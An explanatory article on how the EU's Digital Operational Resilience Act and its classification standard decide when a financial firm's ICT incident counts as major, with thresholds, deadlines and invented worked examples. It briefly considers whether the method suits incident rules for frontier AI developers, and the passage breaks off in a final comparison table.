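# How the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act Classifies Major Incidents, and Whether Its Method Suits Frontier AI

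## What DORA asks financial firms to report

The Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2554*, 2022), is the EU's law on how banks, insurers, stock exchanges and other financial firms must protect their computer systems and keep working when those systems fail. The EU published it on 27 December 2022, and its rules apply from 17 January 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023).

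ICT (information and communication technology) is the legal term for roughly what most people call IT. EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, the EU's plain-language summary of DORA, describes the aim as making firms able to withstand, respond to and recover from any ICT disruption or threat. Firms therefore have to manage their ICT risk, test their systems, monitor outside suppliers, and report serious incidents to their supervisor. Reporting only works if everyone agrees on which incidents are serious.

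### Why the EU wanted one regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, lawmakers concentrated on how much capital banks must hold and how they should survive losses. The post-crisis rules often dealt with ICT risk indirectly, by requiring extra capital to cover it. That capital helps a bank absorb a loss but does not help it detect an intruder or restart a payment system.

Before DORA, incident reporting rules had developed piecemeal. Banks and payment firms had reported major payment incidents since 2018 under the revised Payment Services Directive, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). A 2016 cybersecurity directive covered banks, trading venues and central counterparties (the clearing houses that stand between buyer and seller), but in practice only those that a Member State had identified as essential. The largest banks reported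 cyber incidents separately to the European Central Bank (ECB). Member States also differed on how severe an incident had to be before a firm must report it, and on what to call it.

DORA's recitals, the numbered explanatory paragraphs before its articles, give the example of a single firm with banking, investment and payment licences, each issued by a different authority in one or several countries. Such a firm could have had to report one serious outage several times, under several definitions. Supervisors could not easily compare or pool reports that measured different things.

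Pooling incident reports helps supervisors in one country learn of problems in another that could affect their own firms. The European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, warned in 2020 that a local cyber incident at any of roughly 22,000 EU financial firms could quickly spread to the rest. DORA puts all of these firms under one framework. It also replaces the older payment reporting, so banks and payment firms now report serious payment incidents under DORA even when the cause had nothing to do with ICT.

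### Who reports, and to whom

DORA covers 20 types of "financial entity", including banks, payment institutions, investment firms, crypto-asset service providers, trading venues, clearing houses, fund managers, insurers, occupational pension funds, credit rating agencies and crowdfunding platforms. It exempts some of the smallest operators, such as pension institutions whose schemes have no more than 15 members in total. DORA also applies in the three European Economic Area countries outside the EU. It took effect in Liechtenstein and Norway during 2025 and in Iceland on 1 January 2026.

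The twenty-first entry in Article 2 is ICT third-party service providers, which include the cloud companies that many banks rely on. DORA regulates these providers but does not count them as financial entities, and the duty to report incidents stays with the financial firms. If one provider's failure disrupts forty banks, each bank that is affected seriously enough must report its own damage to its own supervisor. Under certain conditions, the provider may file a combined report on the banks' behalf. A count of DORA incidents therefore reflects the number of affected firms more than the number of separate events.

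Firms report to their "competent authority", normally the national financial supervisor. Where several national authorities supervise the same firm, the Member State must choose one to receive its reports. The biggest banks also report to their national authority, which must immediately pass the report to the ECB. In *Duplicate ICT Incident Reporting*, a published question to the European Banking Authority, an association asks whether large banks must still file the ECB's separate cyber report alongside the DORA one. The answer starts from DORA's aim of a single harmonised reporting channel.

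The national authority sends details of the incident to one of the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs): the EBA for banking, EIOPA for insurance and pensions, or ESMA for markets. Depending on the case, it also sends them to the ECB, national cybersecurity bodies, and the authorities that wind up failing banks. The ESAs and the ECB then judge whether supervisors in other Member States need to know.

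The authority must acknowledge each report and may, "where feasible", offer the firm guidance or anonymised intelligence on similar threats. FMA's *DORA*, the guidance page of Austria's financial supervisor, describes the supervisor's role in these terms. If an incident affects clients' financial interests, the firm informs them directly and without undue delay.

### Two definitions and a gap

DORA has two definitions that do the sorting. Under Article 3(8), an ICT-related incident is an event, or a series of linked events, that meets three conditions:

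- The firm did not plan it.
- It compromises the security of network and information systems.
- It has an adverse impact on the firm's services, or on the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data.

Scheduled maintenance fails the first condition. A phishing email that nobody opens fails the other two and is at most a "cyber threat", which a firm may report voluntarily if it is significant enough. Firms must record every ICT-related incident but need to report only the major ones.

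Article 3(10) defines a major ICT-related incident as one with a "high adverse impact" on the systems that support the firm's "critical or important functions". Under Article 3(22), a function is critical or important if its disruption would materially impair the firm's financial performance, the soundness or continuity of its services, or its compliance with the conditions of its licence. DORA has no similar definition of "high adverse impact".

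The definition does not specify a unit for measuring impact, such as customers, minutes or euros, or how adverse an impact must be to count as high. If a bank's mobile app went down for ninety minutes on a Monday morning and one customer in twelve could not log in, the bank's head of operations could say the impact was not high and the supervisor could say it was, without either misreading the law.

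In a worse hypothetical case, someone uses a stolen password to spend a night inside the same bank's payment system but changes nothing. No customer notices, and on Monday the impact appears close to nil. Yet the supervisor would probably rather hear about this incident than the previous one.

Article 18 supplements the definition with a list of factors that firms must consider. These are clients, counterparties and transactions, reputation, duration, geographical spread, data losses, the criticality of the services affected, and economic impact. The article contains almost no numbers and instead required the ESAs to draft the thresholds by 17 January 2024. The resulting classification standard, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), turns the list into seven criteria and states when an incident counts as major. In outline, the incident must affect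 critical services and either involve a malicious intrusion that may lead to data loss or cross two of six further thresholds. In daily use, compliance officers apply this test instead of judging whether the impact was "high" under the definition.

### What classification sets off

Once a firm classifies an incident as major, it must send its supervisor three reports. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets their deadlines and contents.

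| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Initial notification | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it | What happened, how and when the firm detected it, which criteria made it major, which Member States it affects |
| Intermediate report | Within 72 hours of submitting the initial notification, with an update once normal activity resumes | How the incident met the criteria, which functions and systems it hit, the attacker's techniques if there was one, temporary fixes |
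| Final report | Within one month of the latest intermediate report | Root causes, how and when the firm resolved the incident, costs, losses and any money recovered |

Suppose a bank becomes aware of a problem at 9:00 on Monday and classifies it as major at 15:00. The initial notification is due within four hours, by 19:00 that day. If the bank files at 19:00, the intermediate report is due by 19:00 on Thursday, and the final report a month after that, or later if the bank has sent updates in between. If the bank instead classifies the problem at 7:00 on Tuesday, the notification is due by 9:00 rather than 11:00, because the bank must also file within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem.

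If a firm classifies an incident as major more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it, it has four hours from classification to report it. A firm that classifies 23 hours after becoming aware therefore has one hour left to report, while a firm that classifies after 25 hours has four. This seemingly odd result follows from tying the reporting duty to the firm's own decision. The European Commission explains that it wanted reports as fast as possible after classification, with some flexibility for firms that need more time to handle the incident, especially where the service isn't time-critical. The regulation sets no deadline for the classification itself.

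A firm that cannot meet a reporting deadline must tell the authority before the deadline passes and explain the delay. When a deadline falls on a weekend or bank holiday, many firms are allowed to report by noon on the next working day. Banks, clearing houses and trading venues can do this only for the final report.

### The firm is its own judge

Firms classify their own incidents under Article 18, with no supervisor present. In the first hours, nobody outside the firm may know that anything is wrong. The people who must decide whether an incident is major are often the ones trying to fix it, or work alongside them. To avoid burdening firms with paperwork while they are still handling the incident, the Commission limited the initial notification to the most significant information.

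Firms also have to classify incidents with limited information. Four hours into an outage, a bank knows that its app is down and can look up how many people log in on a normal Monday. It probably doesn't know the root cause, the final cost, or whether any data leaked. The classification standard therefore lets firms estimate when an incident will end and what it will cost. A firm that can't count the affected clients may estimate the number from comparable past periods. The firm replaces these estimates with actual figures in its final report. If a firm later decides that an incident wasn't major, it can reclassify it and tell the authority.

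A workable rule therefore needs thresholds that a tired team with partial data can apply, and that team works for a company that may not want the attention. A firm can pay a specialist to file its reports, but it stays fully responsible for them, and national law provides penalties for breaches. Those checks come after the fact, so during an incident the supervisor depends on the firm's judgement.

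### Criteria, thresholds and two ways to be wrong

A *criterion* is one dimension for assessing an incident, such as the number of clients affected. A *materiality threshold* is the level at which a criterion counts as met. For example, an incident that affects more than 10% of the clients using a service meets the threshold for clients. A *composite rule*, such as DORA's, combines several criteria to classify an incident. A *single harm cutoff* uses the amount of one kind of harm, such as deaths or financial losses. A hypothetical example is "Report every incident that costs more than €1 million."

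A single harm cutoff is easy to understand and requires estimating only one number, but it misses any harm that isn't measured in its unit. The intruder with the stolen password has cost the bank nothing by Monday morning, so the hypothetical €1 million rule would not require a report, and even a €1,000 cutoff might not.

Any threshold can lead to *overreporting*, where firms report incidents that don't matter to the supervisor, or *underreporting*, where they fail to report incidents that do. Lowering a single cutoff brings in more serious incidents but also more trivial ones. The author of a composite rule can also add another way to qualify for a type of incident that the other criteria miss, or require two thresholds together to exclude trivial incidents, although a composite rule has more parts that a firm can misapply.

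In DORA's recitals, the European Union says the thresholds should cover "only major" incidents. In the recitals of the classification standard, the European Commission says it wants to capture every relevant type of incident, particularly intrusions, which can have serious consequences but which many of the criteria may fail to capture.

Overreporting takes up staff time at the firm while it is still handling the incident, and the time of the supervisor who has to read the report. Underreporting leaves the supervisor uninformed and other firms exposed to whatever caused the incident. Overreporting is also easier to notice. A supervisor who receives too many trivial reports knows it within weeks, but incidents that firms wrongly classified as minor stay in the firms' own logs, and a supervisor finds them only by looking for them or when something bigger happens. Supervisors who adjust a rule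 based on the reports they receive will therefore tend to see overreporting as the problem, whether or not it is the larger one.

DORA has no provisions on licences for AI developers, but it is relevant to proposals to license the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. If a regulator will reconsider a licence after a serious incident, someone has to define beforehand which incidents are serious enough. A phrase like "high adverse impact" would leave an AI company and its regulator with the same disagreement as the bank and its supervisor.

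## The seven criteria and how each is measured

Articles 1 to 7 of the classification standard define the seven criteria, and Article 9 sets the materiality thresholds. Every criterion has a threshold except the criticality of the services affected, because that is the entry condition every major incident must meet.

| Criterion | Threshold | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Clients, financial counterparts and transactions | Any one of: more than 10% of the clients using the service; more than 100,000 of those clients; more than 30% of the counterparts involved in the service; more than 10% of its average daily transactions by number; more than 10% by value; any client or counterpart that the firm has identified as relevant | Clients, counterparts, transactions, euros; none for relevance |
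| Reputational impact | Any one of: media coverage; repeated complaints from different clients; actual or likely failure to meet regulatory requirements; actual or likely loss of clients with a material effect on the business | None (yes or no) |
| Duration and service downtime | Incident longer than 24 hours, or downtime longer than 2 hours for ICT services that support critical or important functions | Hours |
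| Geographical spread | Impact in two or more Member States | Member States |
| Data losses | Harm to data that hinders the firm's business objectives or its compliance with regulation, or a malicious intrusion that may lead to data loss | None (yes or no) |
| Economic impact | Costs and losses above €100,000 | Euros |
| Criticality of services affected | No threshold; any one of three conditions | None (yes or no) |

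DORA's Article 18 lists its factors under six letters, (a) to (f). Letter (a) covers clients, counterparts and transactions, and also reputation. The European Commission split that letter into two criteria and made one from each of the other five, for a total of seven. The split matters because meeting two thresholds can be enough to make an incident major. An outage that locks out many clients and gets into the newspapers meets two thresholds, both from letter (a).

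### Clients, counterparts and transactions

Any one of the six conditions in the table's first row is enough to meet this threshold. Two of them concern the number of affected clients. The Commission counts all people and companies that could not use the service during the incident or were otherwise harmed by it, as well as third parties whom the contract explicitly names as beneficiaries of the service. If an insurer's claims system fails, employees insured under their employer's group policy may therefore count alongside the employer.

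The 10% condition compares the affected clients with all clients of the affected service, rather than with all of the firm's clients. Suppose a bank has two million customers, of whom 30,000 trade shares through it. If share trading fails for 3,001 of them, the bank has crossed the threshold, even though more than 99.8% of its customers are unaffected.

The Commission added the 100,000 figure to capture incidents that affect many clients but stay under 10%, which it expected mainly at larger firms. The effective threshold is whichever is smaller, 10% of the service's clients or 100,000, so the absolute figure matters only for services with more than a million clients.

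| Clients using the service | Firm meets the threshold above | Share of clients |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | 10% |
| 200,000 | 20,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 5,000,000 | 100,000 | 2% |
| 20,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.5% |

A relative threshold, such as the 10%, measures the share of a firm's clients affected, while an absolute one measures how many people are affected. If only the percentage applied, a bank with ten million app users could lock out 900,000 of them without meeting the threshold, and if only the absolute figure applied, a small payment firm could lock out all its clients without meeting it. The bank from the previous section, whose app failed for one customer in twelve, falls below the 10% because only 8.3% of its customers were affected. It would still meet the threshold if the app had more than 1.2 million users, since more than 100,000 would then be affected.

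A firm and its supervisor can disagree about how many clients were affected and how many use the service. A bank can see from its login records who tried to get in and failed, but the Commission's definition covers every client who was unable to use the service, which, read literally, includes a customer who was asleep at the time. The Commission also set no period for deciding who is "using" a service. Suppose 500,000 people have registered for an app, 300,000 of them opened it in the past month, and a fault locks out 40,000. The fault has affected 8% of registered users but 13% of recent ones.

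Financial counterparts are the other firms with which the firm has a contract, such as the brokers and banks that trade with it. An incident meets this condition if it affects more than 30% of the counterparts involved in providing the service. The firm usually knows them by name and can count them quickly. There are often few of them, so each one adds a lot to the percentage, and a firm with ten counterparts crosses the threshold at the fourth. The Commission set no absolute number for counterparts, so an incident at a clearing house with 200 of them can affect 60 without meeting this condition.

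Transactions count if they involve a monetary amount and at least one part takes place in the EU. The Commission's recitals extend the term beyond payments to exchanges of securities, crypto-assets, commodities or any other asset, including assets handed over as margin or collateral (security for a debt or a trade). The firm compares the number and the value of affected transactions separately with the service's daily averages.

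These two comparisons can give very different results. For example, if a service averages 20,000 payments a day worth €400 million in total, a fault that blocks 300 corporate payments worth €60 million affects 1.5% of the daily average by number but 15% by value, so the incident meets the threshold on value alone.

Because the denominator is a full day's average, this condition can also work as a time limit. If a service processes its transactions evenly over an eight-hour day, a complete failure affects 10% of them after 48 minutes. On payday, when there are more transactions than usual, the failure reaches 10% of the daily average sooner. The Commission didn't specify how many months the average should cover, so a firm with a strongly seasonal business could get different results by choosing a different period. It also didn't specify whether a payment that arrives an hour late counts as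 affected.

The last condition is met if the incident affects even one client or counterpart that the firm has identified as relevant. To decide whether a client is relevant, the firm considers how far harm to that client would hinder the firm's own business objectives and whether it could affect market efficiency. A fund administrator with 400 small clients and one pension fund that brings in half its revenue would probably have to treat the pension fund as relevant. If the firm listed such clients beforehand, it can check this condition within minutes. Otherwise its staff must decide during the incident, knowing that a yes may lead to a report.

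If a firm has to estimate these numbers in the first hours, the result depends on which earlier period it uses for comparison. Earlier Mondays are the obvious choice for a Monday morning outage, unless that Monday is also the first working day of the month. A supervisor can dispute the choice and later check the estimate against the actual records.

### Duration and service downtime

Firms measure both how long an incident lasts and how much service downtime it causes. Duration runs from when the incident occurs until the firm resolves it, and the threshold is 24 hours. Downtime is the time a service is fully or partly unavailable. Its threshold is two hours and applies only to ICT services that support critical or important functions.

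If a firm cannot tell when an incident began, it measures the duration from the moment of detection, or from the first trace in its logs or other data if it learns that the incident began earlier. Suppose the intruder with the stolen password entered the bank's payment system at 23:00 on Sunday and the bank discovered this at 9:00 on Monday. With good logs, the bank knows that the incident is already ten hours old and will pass 24 hours at 23:00 on Monday. Without logs, it would measure from 9:00 and reach 24 hours at 9:00 on Tuesday. Poor record-keeping therefore lets a firm start measuring later, although a supervisor would probably want to know about the poor records too.

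The end of the incident is harder to establish because the Commission did not define when a firm has "resolved" one. In the intruder's case, it could be when the intruder logs out, when the bank resets the password, or when the bank finishes checking that nothing has changed, and these may be days apart.

A partial outage that locks out one customer in twelve counts for as much downtime as a complete outage of the same length. Outages that affect only the firm's own staff also count, since the Commission included internal users. Downtime ends when the service returns to its earlier level, unless the interruption still delays services after normal operations resume. In that case, the firm counts from the start of the incident until it has fully provided the delayed service. If a payment system fails from 9:00 to 10:00 and the bank needs until 13:00 to work through the queue, the downtime is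 four hours.

This backlog rule could change the result for the ninety-minute app outage, which is under the limit on its own. If customers' transfers piled up during the outage and the bank took another hour to execute them, the downtime would be two and a half hours.

The two-hour threshold is among the easiest to apply early, because staff can usually see that a service is down and look up when it failed. They may still disagree about slow services, because the Commission set no minimum loss of service. If logging in takes forty seconds instead of two, some would call the app partly unavailable and others would call it slow. The 24-hour threshold is harder to apply on the first day. Unless the incident went unnoticed for a long time, 24 hours have not yet passed, so the firm has to estimate when it will fix the problem. Engineers often underestimate repair times, which would make firms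 less likely to report.

### Geographical spread

An incident meets the threshold for geographical spread if it has an impact in two or more Member States. The Commission confined the criterion to cross-border effects because the other criteria already capture what happens within one country. An outage that affects customers throughout Poland and nowhere else therefore does not meet the threshold, while a much smaller one that affects customers in Belgium and Luxembourg may. Effects outside the EU, such as in London or New York, do not count.

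Firms look for effects on their clients and counterparts in other Member States, and on their branches and group companies there. As far as they have the information, they also check whether any market infrastructure or outside provider could pass the problem on to financial firms in other countries.

A bank already knows where its clients live and where it has branches, so it can usually answer the first two parts quickly. It may not know which other firms use the same supplier. The Commission's qualification about available information means a bank does not have to investigate its supplier's other customers, but two banks that suffer the same supplier failure may give different answers.

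The number of Member States is easy to count once everyone agrees on what an impact is. Firms must consider in particular how significant the effects abroad are, but Article 9 sets no minimum level of significance. If a failure at a bank in Vienna locks out its Austrian customers and three customers who have moved to Bratislava, the incident could be said to affect two Member States, or only one if the effect in Slovakia is considered too small to count. It is also unclear whether the firm's home country counts, because Article 4 refers to impact in "other" Member States while Article 9 requires "two or more". The natural reading is that it does, since the Commission's stated aim was to capture cross-border impact.

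Whether an incident meets this criterion also depends on how the firm is organised. If a banking group runs one IT platform for branches in twelve countries, almost any platform-wide fault will meet it. A savings bank whose clients all live in one country can meet the criterion only through effects on other firms that depend on the bank or its suppliers.

### Data losses

The name of this criterion is narrower than its content, because an incident can meet it without any data disappearing. The Commission distinguishes four kinds of harm to data:

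- **Availability:** the firm, its clients or its counterparts cannot get at the data or use it when they need it, whether temporarily or permanently.
- **Authenticity:** the incident has made the source of the data untrustworthy.
- **Integrity:** someone or something has changed the data without authorisation and made it inaccurate or incomplete.
- **Confidentiality:** an unauthorised person or system has seen or received the data.

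Under these definitions, an outage that stops customers from seeing their balances is an availability problem. Most outages would meet the criterion if that were enough, so Article 9 also requires that the harm to data affects, or will affect, the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements.

The Commission set no minimum number of records. A firm that loses a single file needed for a regulatory return may meet the threshold, while one that exposes thousands of outdated marketing addresses could argue that it does not. The firm has to judge both what happened to the data and how that affects the business. It may know within minutes that data is unavailable, but forensic staff can take days or weeks to establish whether an intruder copied anything. The classification standard does not change the firm's separate duties under EU data protection law if the incident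 is also a breach of personal data.

The threshold has a second part, for intrusions whose effect on data is still unknown. An incident meets it if someone gains successful, malicious and unauthorised access to a firm's network and information systems and this access "may result in data losses". This is the stand-alone trigger, which the Commission wrote for intrusions that the other criteria may miss. The intrusion with the stolen password meets it if the access was malicious and gave the intruder a chance to read or change data, even if the bank doesn't yet know whether the intruder did so.

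Firms can usually establish early whether access was successful and unauthorised. They may have more trouble with "malicious", because it concerns the intruder's intentions. The Commission offers no definition that settles whether the term covers a security researcher who breaks in uninvited and then tells the bank how to close the gap, or an employee who looks up a neighbour's account out of curiosity.

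National supervisors have already disagreed about what this trigger covers. In November 2025 BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, asked the European Banking Authority about phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away their passwords. It asked whether a bank has suffered a reportable incident if a customer clicks on a link in a private email and a criminal then gets into the customer's account. BaFin said national authorities were handling such cases differently. It warned that if these cases counted as incidents, almost all of them would be reportable, because they regularly involve malicious access and possible data loss, and that this would create a lot of extra work for firms.

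The EBA published the answer, which the three ESAs had prepared jointly, in February 2026. It relies on the definition of an ICT-related incident and does not settle what counts as malicious access. Phishing in the customer's private sphere is not an ICT-related incident under DORA if it does not affect the services of the firm or its suppliers, so the firm does not need to check it against the thresholds. However, phishing emails to employees that lead to an intrusion can count as ICT-related incidents, as can a widescale campaign against customers that affects the firm's services.

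The answer excludes the many single-customer cases that worried BaFin, but it sets no numerical threshold for "widescale". If criminals empty 2,000 accounts in a week, the bank may have to block transfers for everyone while it investigates, which would clearly disrupt its services. If it blocks only those 2,000 accounts, it is less clear whether its services have been disrupted.

### Reputational impact

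A firm meets this threshold if any one of four things happens:

- The media have covered the incident.
- Different clients or counterparts have complained repeatedly about client-facing services or critical business relationships.
- The firm is unable, or is likely to be unable, to meet regulatory requirements because of the incident.
- The firm will lose clients or counterparts, or is likely to, with a material effect on its business.

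Firms must also consider how much visibility the incident has gained or is likely to gain under each of these headings. The Commission set no scale for visibility and no minimum for any of the four.

A press officer can check media coverage within minutes, but coverage can change at any time. An incident may fall short of the threshold at 14:00 and meet it at 14:10 because a news site has published a story, even though nothing has changed in the bank's systems. The Commission did not specify how large an outlet has to be or whether a widely shared social media post counts as media. Coverage also depends on who the firm is. Journalists are more likely to write about a short outage at a country's largest bank than about a longer one at a firm that processes payments for other companies, even if the longer one does more harm.

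Firms can count complaints, and their support desks usually see them early, but each firm decides how many make them "repetitive". A firm can rarely forecast the likely loss of clients with confidence on the first day, and its hope of keeping them gives it a reason to be optimistic.

The condition about regulatory requirements is an odd fit, since a firm can miss a regulatory deadline without anyone but its supervisor knowing. It also overlaps with the threshold for data losses. If an incident corrupts data a firm needs for a mandatory report, so the firm will be unable to file it, the incident can meet both thresholds.

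### Economic impact

The threshold for economic impact is €100,000 in costs and losses that the firm has incurred or is likely to incur. Firms add up eight types of cost:

- stolen money or assets for which the firm is liable
- replacement or relocation of software, hardware or infrastructure
- staff
- fees for breaking contractual obligations
- redress and compensation for customers
- lost revenue
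- communications
- outside advice, including lawyers, forensic specialists and remediation services

When firms add up the costs and losses from an incident, they leave out the ordinary costs of running the business, such as general maintenance, insurance premiums and keeping staff skills up to date. They also exclude improvements made after the incident. The total is gross, so a firm may not subtract what it later recovers from an insurer or anyone else. The Commission wanted the calculation to match banks' existing operational risk rules as far as possible, so that banks would not have to value the same loss in two incompatible ways.

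Here is a made-up example of a bank that adds up the cost of an outage:

| Item | Amount | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| 400 hours of staff time at €80 an hour | €32,000 | Yes |
| Outside forensic firm | €30,000 | Yes |
| €10 compensation for each of 3,000 customers | €30,000 | Yes |
| Fees the bank could not earn during the outage | €12,000 | Yes |
| Larger servers, bought afterwards to improve capacity | €200,000 | No, because they are an improvement |
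| Annual insurance premium | €25,000 | No |
| Insurance payout | €50,000 | No, the bank may not subtract it |

The total is €104,000, just over the threshold. Without the staff time it would be €72,000, well below it.

The treatment of staff time therefore matters, but the regulation left it unclear. Article 7 mentions overtime pay, recruitment and relocation, but not the normal salary of an employee who drops other work to deal with an incident. A national supervisor asked about this, and about staff already employed specifically to handle incidents. The EBA published the ESAs' joint answer as Q&A 2025_7439. Under that answer, working time that a firm can clearly allocate to an incident counts, even if the firm had already planned and budgeted for it. Overtime counts even if employees are given time off instead of money. Training meant to prevent incidents does not count, but retraining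 staff whom the firm had to reassign because of an incident does.

The ESAs' reason was consistency between firms with different internal arrangements. If the cost of budgeted staff did not count, a bank with its own response team could stay under €100,000 while a bank that hired the same help from outside went over it. The answer still lets each firm choose how to calculate staff costs, because cost structures vary. Firms can value an hour of an engineer's time at basic salary or include pension contributions and office costs, and in a case as close as the example above, that choice may decide whether the threshold is met. A similar problem arises when a firm replaces a broken server with a better one, because it must count the cost of replacement but exclude the cost of the improvement.

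Economic impact is usually the last criterion a firm can measure. In the first hours, the firm may have a rough idea of staff time and can estimate compensation by multiplying the number of affected customers by a likely payment. Legal fees, lost revenue and contractual penalties may not be known for months. The threshold includes costs that are "likely" to exceed €100,000, so firms can't wait for final figures.

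The €100,000 threshold, unlike the 10% threshold for clients, does not change with the size of the firm. It equals 5% of annual revenue for a payment firm that earns €2 million, and 0.001% for a bank that earns €10 billion. A big bank can spend that much on a single day of meetings with lawyers and engineers, so it will reach the threshold in incidents that barely affect its finances. A firm with €600,000 in annual revenue could lose €60,000, a tenth of that revenue, in an incident without meeting this criterion.

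The Commission set both a relative and an absolute threshold for clients affected, and an incident needs to meet only one, so small and large firms can both meet the criterion. It set only an absolute threshold for costs. This is easy to apply and makes firms' reports comparable in euros, but small firms have to rely on the other criteria to show that an incident was serious for them.

### Critical services

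An incident affects critical services, and so meets the entry condition, in any of three situations:

- It affects ICT services or systems that support the firm's critical or important functions.
- It affects financial services that require authorisation or registration, or that a competent authority supervises.
- It is itself a successful, malicious and unauthorised access to the firm's network and information systems.

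These conditions are not numerical. A firm can decide in advance which of its systems support critical functions and which of its services need a licence, so once it knows which system has failed, it can often tell within minutes whether the conditions are met. But the firm itself judges which functions are critical, and a supervisor may disagree. The most disputed cases will probably involve supporting systems. For example, if a bank's internal chat tool fails, staff may still be able to process payments by phone and email, but more slowly.

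Before DORA applied, the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a lobby group for large banks and other market firms, asked whether an incident had to meet all three conditions. AFME worried that if one was enough, the condition on supervised services would lead firms to classify almost every incident as major. It feared that so many reports would make it hard to spot the incidents that could threaten the financial system.

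The EBA answered on 11 December 2024, about five weeks before firms had to start reporting. It said that any one of the three is enough to meet the entry condition, but that an incident must also meet the further conditions in Article 8 to be major. AFME seems to have been right that the entry condition excludes few incidents at a firm whose main business is a licensed service. If a trading app fails, the firm can hardly claim that no supervised service was affected. This implies that the other thresholds must exclude most trivial incidents.

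It is unclear which systems the condition on malicious access covers. In the recitals, the Commission describes it as access to systems that support critical or important functions, and DORA's definition of a major incident also concerns only such systems. Article 6, however, refers simply to the firm's network and information systems, as does the stand-alone trigger in Article 9. If a criminal breaks into the system that employees use to book their holidays, the incident meets the entry condition under the wording of Article 6 but not under the description in the recitals. EU courts use recitals to interpret the articles of a law but do not let them override the wording, which favours the broader reading, though a firm that wants to avoid a report could still argue for the narrower one.

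## How the criteria combine into one verdict

A firm that has worked through the seven criteria has a list of yes-or-no answers, some of which rest on estimates. Article 8(1) of the classification standard, which the European Commission adopted in March 2024, fixes how the firm must combine them into one verdict. As a procedure, it has four steps:

1. Is the event an ICT-related incident or, for a bank or payment firm, a payment-related one? If not, there is nothing to classify.
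2. Did the incident affect critical services? If not, it is not major.
3. Did someone gain successful, malicious and unauthorised access that may lead to data loss? If so, the incident is major.
4. If not, does the incident meet at least two of the other six thresholds? If so, it is major, and otherwise it is not.

The last step applies six thresholds, which cover clients, reputation, duration, geographical spread, harm to data and economic impact. Harm to data is one half of the data-loss threshold, and the other half, the stand-alone trigger, has its own step.

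The rule also fits on one line. Let E stand for the entry condition, M for the stand-alone trigger, and n for the number of the six thresholds that the incident meets:

major = E and (M or n ≥ 2)

Without E, an incident is not major, however many thresholds it meets. Suppose an insurer's recruitment website fails for 30 hours, a newspaper mentions it, and the repair costs €120,000. The incident meets the thresholds for duration, reputation and economic impact, so n is 3. But if nobody broke in and the website supports no critical function or licensed service, the incident is not major.

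### Why malicious access is almost enough by itself

According to the formula, an intrusion needs both E and M. In practice, M nearly always brings E with it, because malicious access is itself one of the three ways to meet the entry condition, and any one of them is enough under the EBA's *Critical Services Affected*, the answer to AFME. The rule therefore nearly reduces to:

major = M or (E and n ≥ 2)

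Break-ins at suppliers may be an exception. The entry condition refers to access to the systems "of the financial entity", while the stand-alone trigger refers to network and information systems without specifying whose they are. If a criminal breaks into a cloud provider and can read a bank's files there, the access arguably meets M without meeting that part of E. The bank would then have to check whether the provider's system supports one of its critical functions, or whether the break-in affected a licensed service. A system that holds payment records would probably meet one of these conditions, but one that holds last year's advertising material may not.

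The event must also be an ICT-related incident. The ESAs relied on this requirement in their answer to BaFin, the EBA's *Classification of phishing-attacks as a reportable major ICT-related incident*. They did not dispute BaFin's view that phishing of single customers would regularly meet the trigger, but they excluded those cases at step 1.

Read literally, the stand-alone trigger would make a suspected data theft major automatically, while a confirmed theft might not be major. The trigger applies only to access "not covered by point (a)", which is the ordinary threshold for harm to data. If an intruder copies a bank's loan files and the bank establishes that the theft will damage its business, the access falls under point (a). It then counts as only one threshold out of six, and the incident would be major only if it met a second.

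The Commission almost certainly did not intend this. According to its recitals, malicious access to systems supporting critical or important functions should "always" count as major. The words "not covered by point (a)" may be there only to stop firms from counting the same intrusion under both parts of the threshold. The problem should also rarely change a classification, since a confirmed theft tends to cost more than €100,000 or to harm many clients. A bank usually has to classify an intrusion before it knows what the intruder took, and it would be strange for the bank to withdraw its report because it later found real damage.

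### How many combinations are major

An incident that affects critical services is major if it meets at least two of the six thresholds. Each threshold is either met or missed, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns. One pattern meets no thresholds and six meet exactly one, so the other 57 (89%) are major. If the rule required three thresholds, 42 patterns would be major, and if it required four, 22 would.

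The patterns are not equally common, so 89% is not the share of incidents that are major. Most everyday faults probably meet no threshold. The number 57 is useful mainly because it shows that once an incident has met one threshold, it needs only one of the other five to count as major.

The rule treats all 15 possible pairs of thresholds as equal, though some sound much more serious than others. A firm meets one pair if it locks out 100,001 clients for more than two hours, and another if a small fault affects a neighbouring country and is reported in a newspaper.

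### Four invented incidents

The following incidents are made up, and each one affects a licensed service or a system that supports a critical function.

A bank's app has 400,000 users, and 60,000 of them (15%), all in one country, cannot log in for 90 minutes. Nobody complains, the press does not report it, no payments queue up, and the bank spends €20,000 on the repair. Customers cannot see their balances, but the bank judges that this does not hinder its business objectives. The incident meets only the threshold for clients, so it is not major. If the outage lasted 130 minutes, it would also meet the threshold for downtime and become major.

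A broker's app shows an error message to 800 of its 50,000 clients (1.6%) for 20 minutes. Most of the affected clients live in the Netherlands, and 30 live in Belgium. A newspaper mentions the fault in two sentences, and the broker spends €3,000. The incident is major because it meets the thresholds for geographical spread and reputation.

Suppose an attacker uses a contractor's stolen password to enter an insurer's claims system, and monitoring software ends the session eleven minutes later. The logs show that the attacker could have opened 5,000 claim files, but not whether they opened any. No customer notices, and the insurer spends €15,000 on the investigation. The incident meets none of the six thresholds but is still major because of the stand-alone trigger.

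Suppose a large bank's payment system stalls for 40 minutes and delays 25 corporate payments worth €80 million, which is 4% of the €2 billion it handles on an average day. One of the payments is for an office building. The buyer misses the deadline and loses the purchase, and the bank later pays the buyer €5 million in compensation. All the affected clients are in one country, the buyer is not on the bank's list of relevant clients, and only the buyer complains. The compensation is fifty times the threshold for economic impact, but the incident meets no other threshold, so it is not major.

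| | Outage, 90 min | Outage, 130 min | Small fault in the press | Short intrusion | Expensive delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients, counterparts, transactions | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
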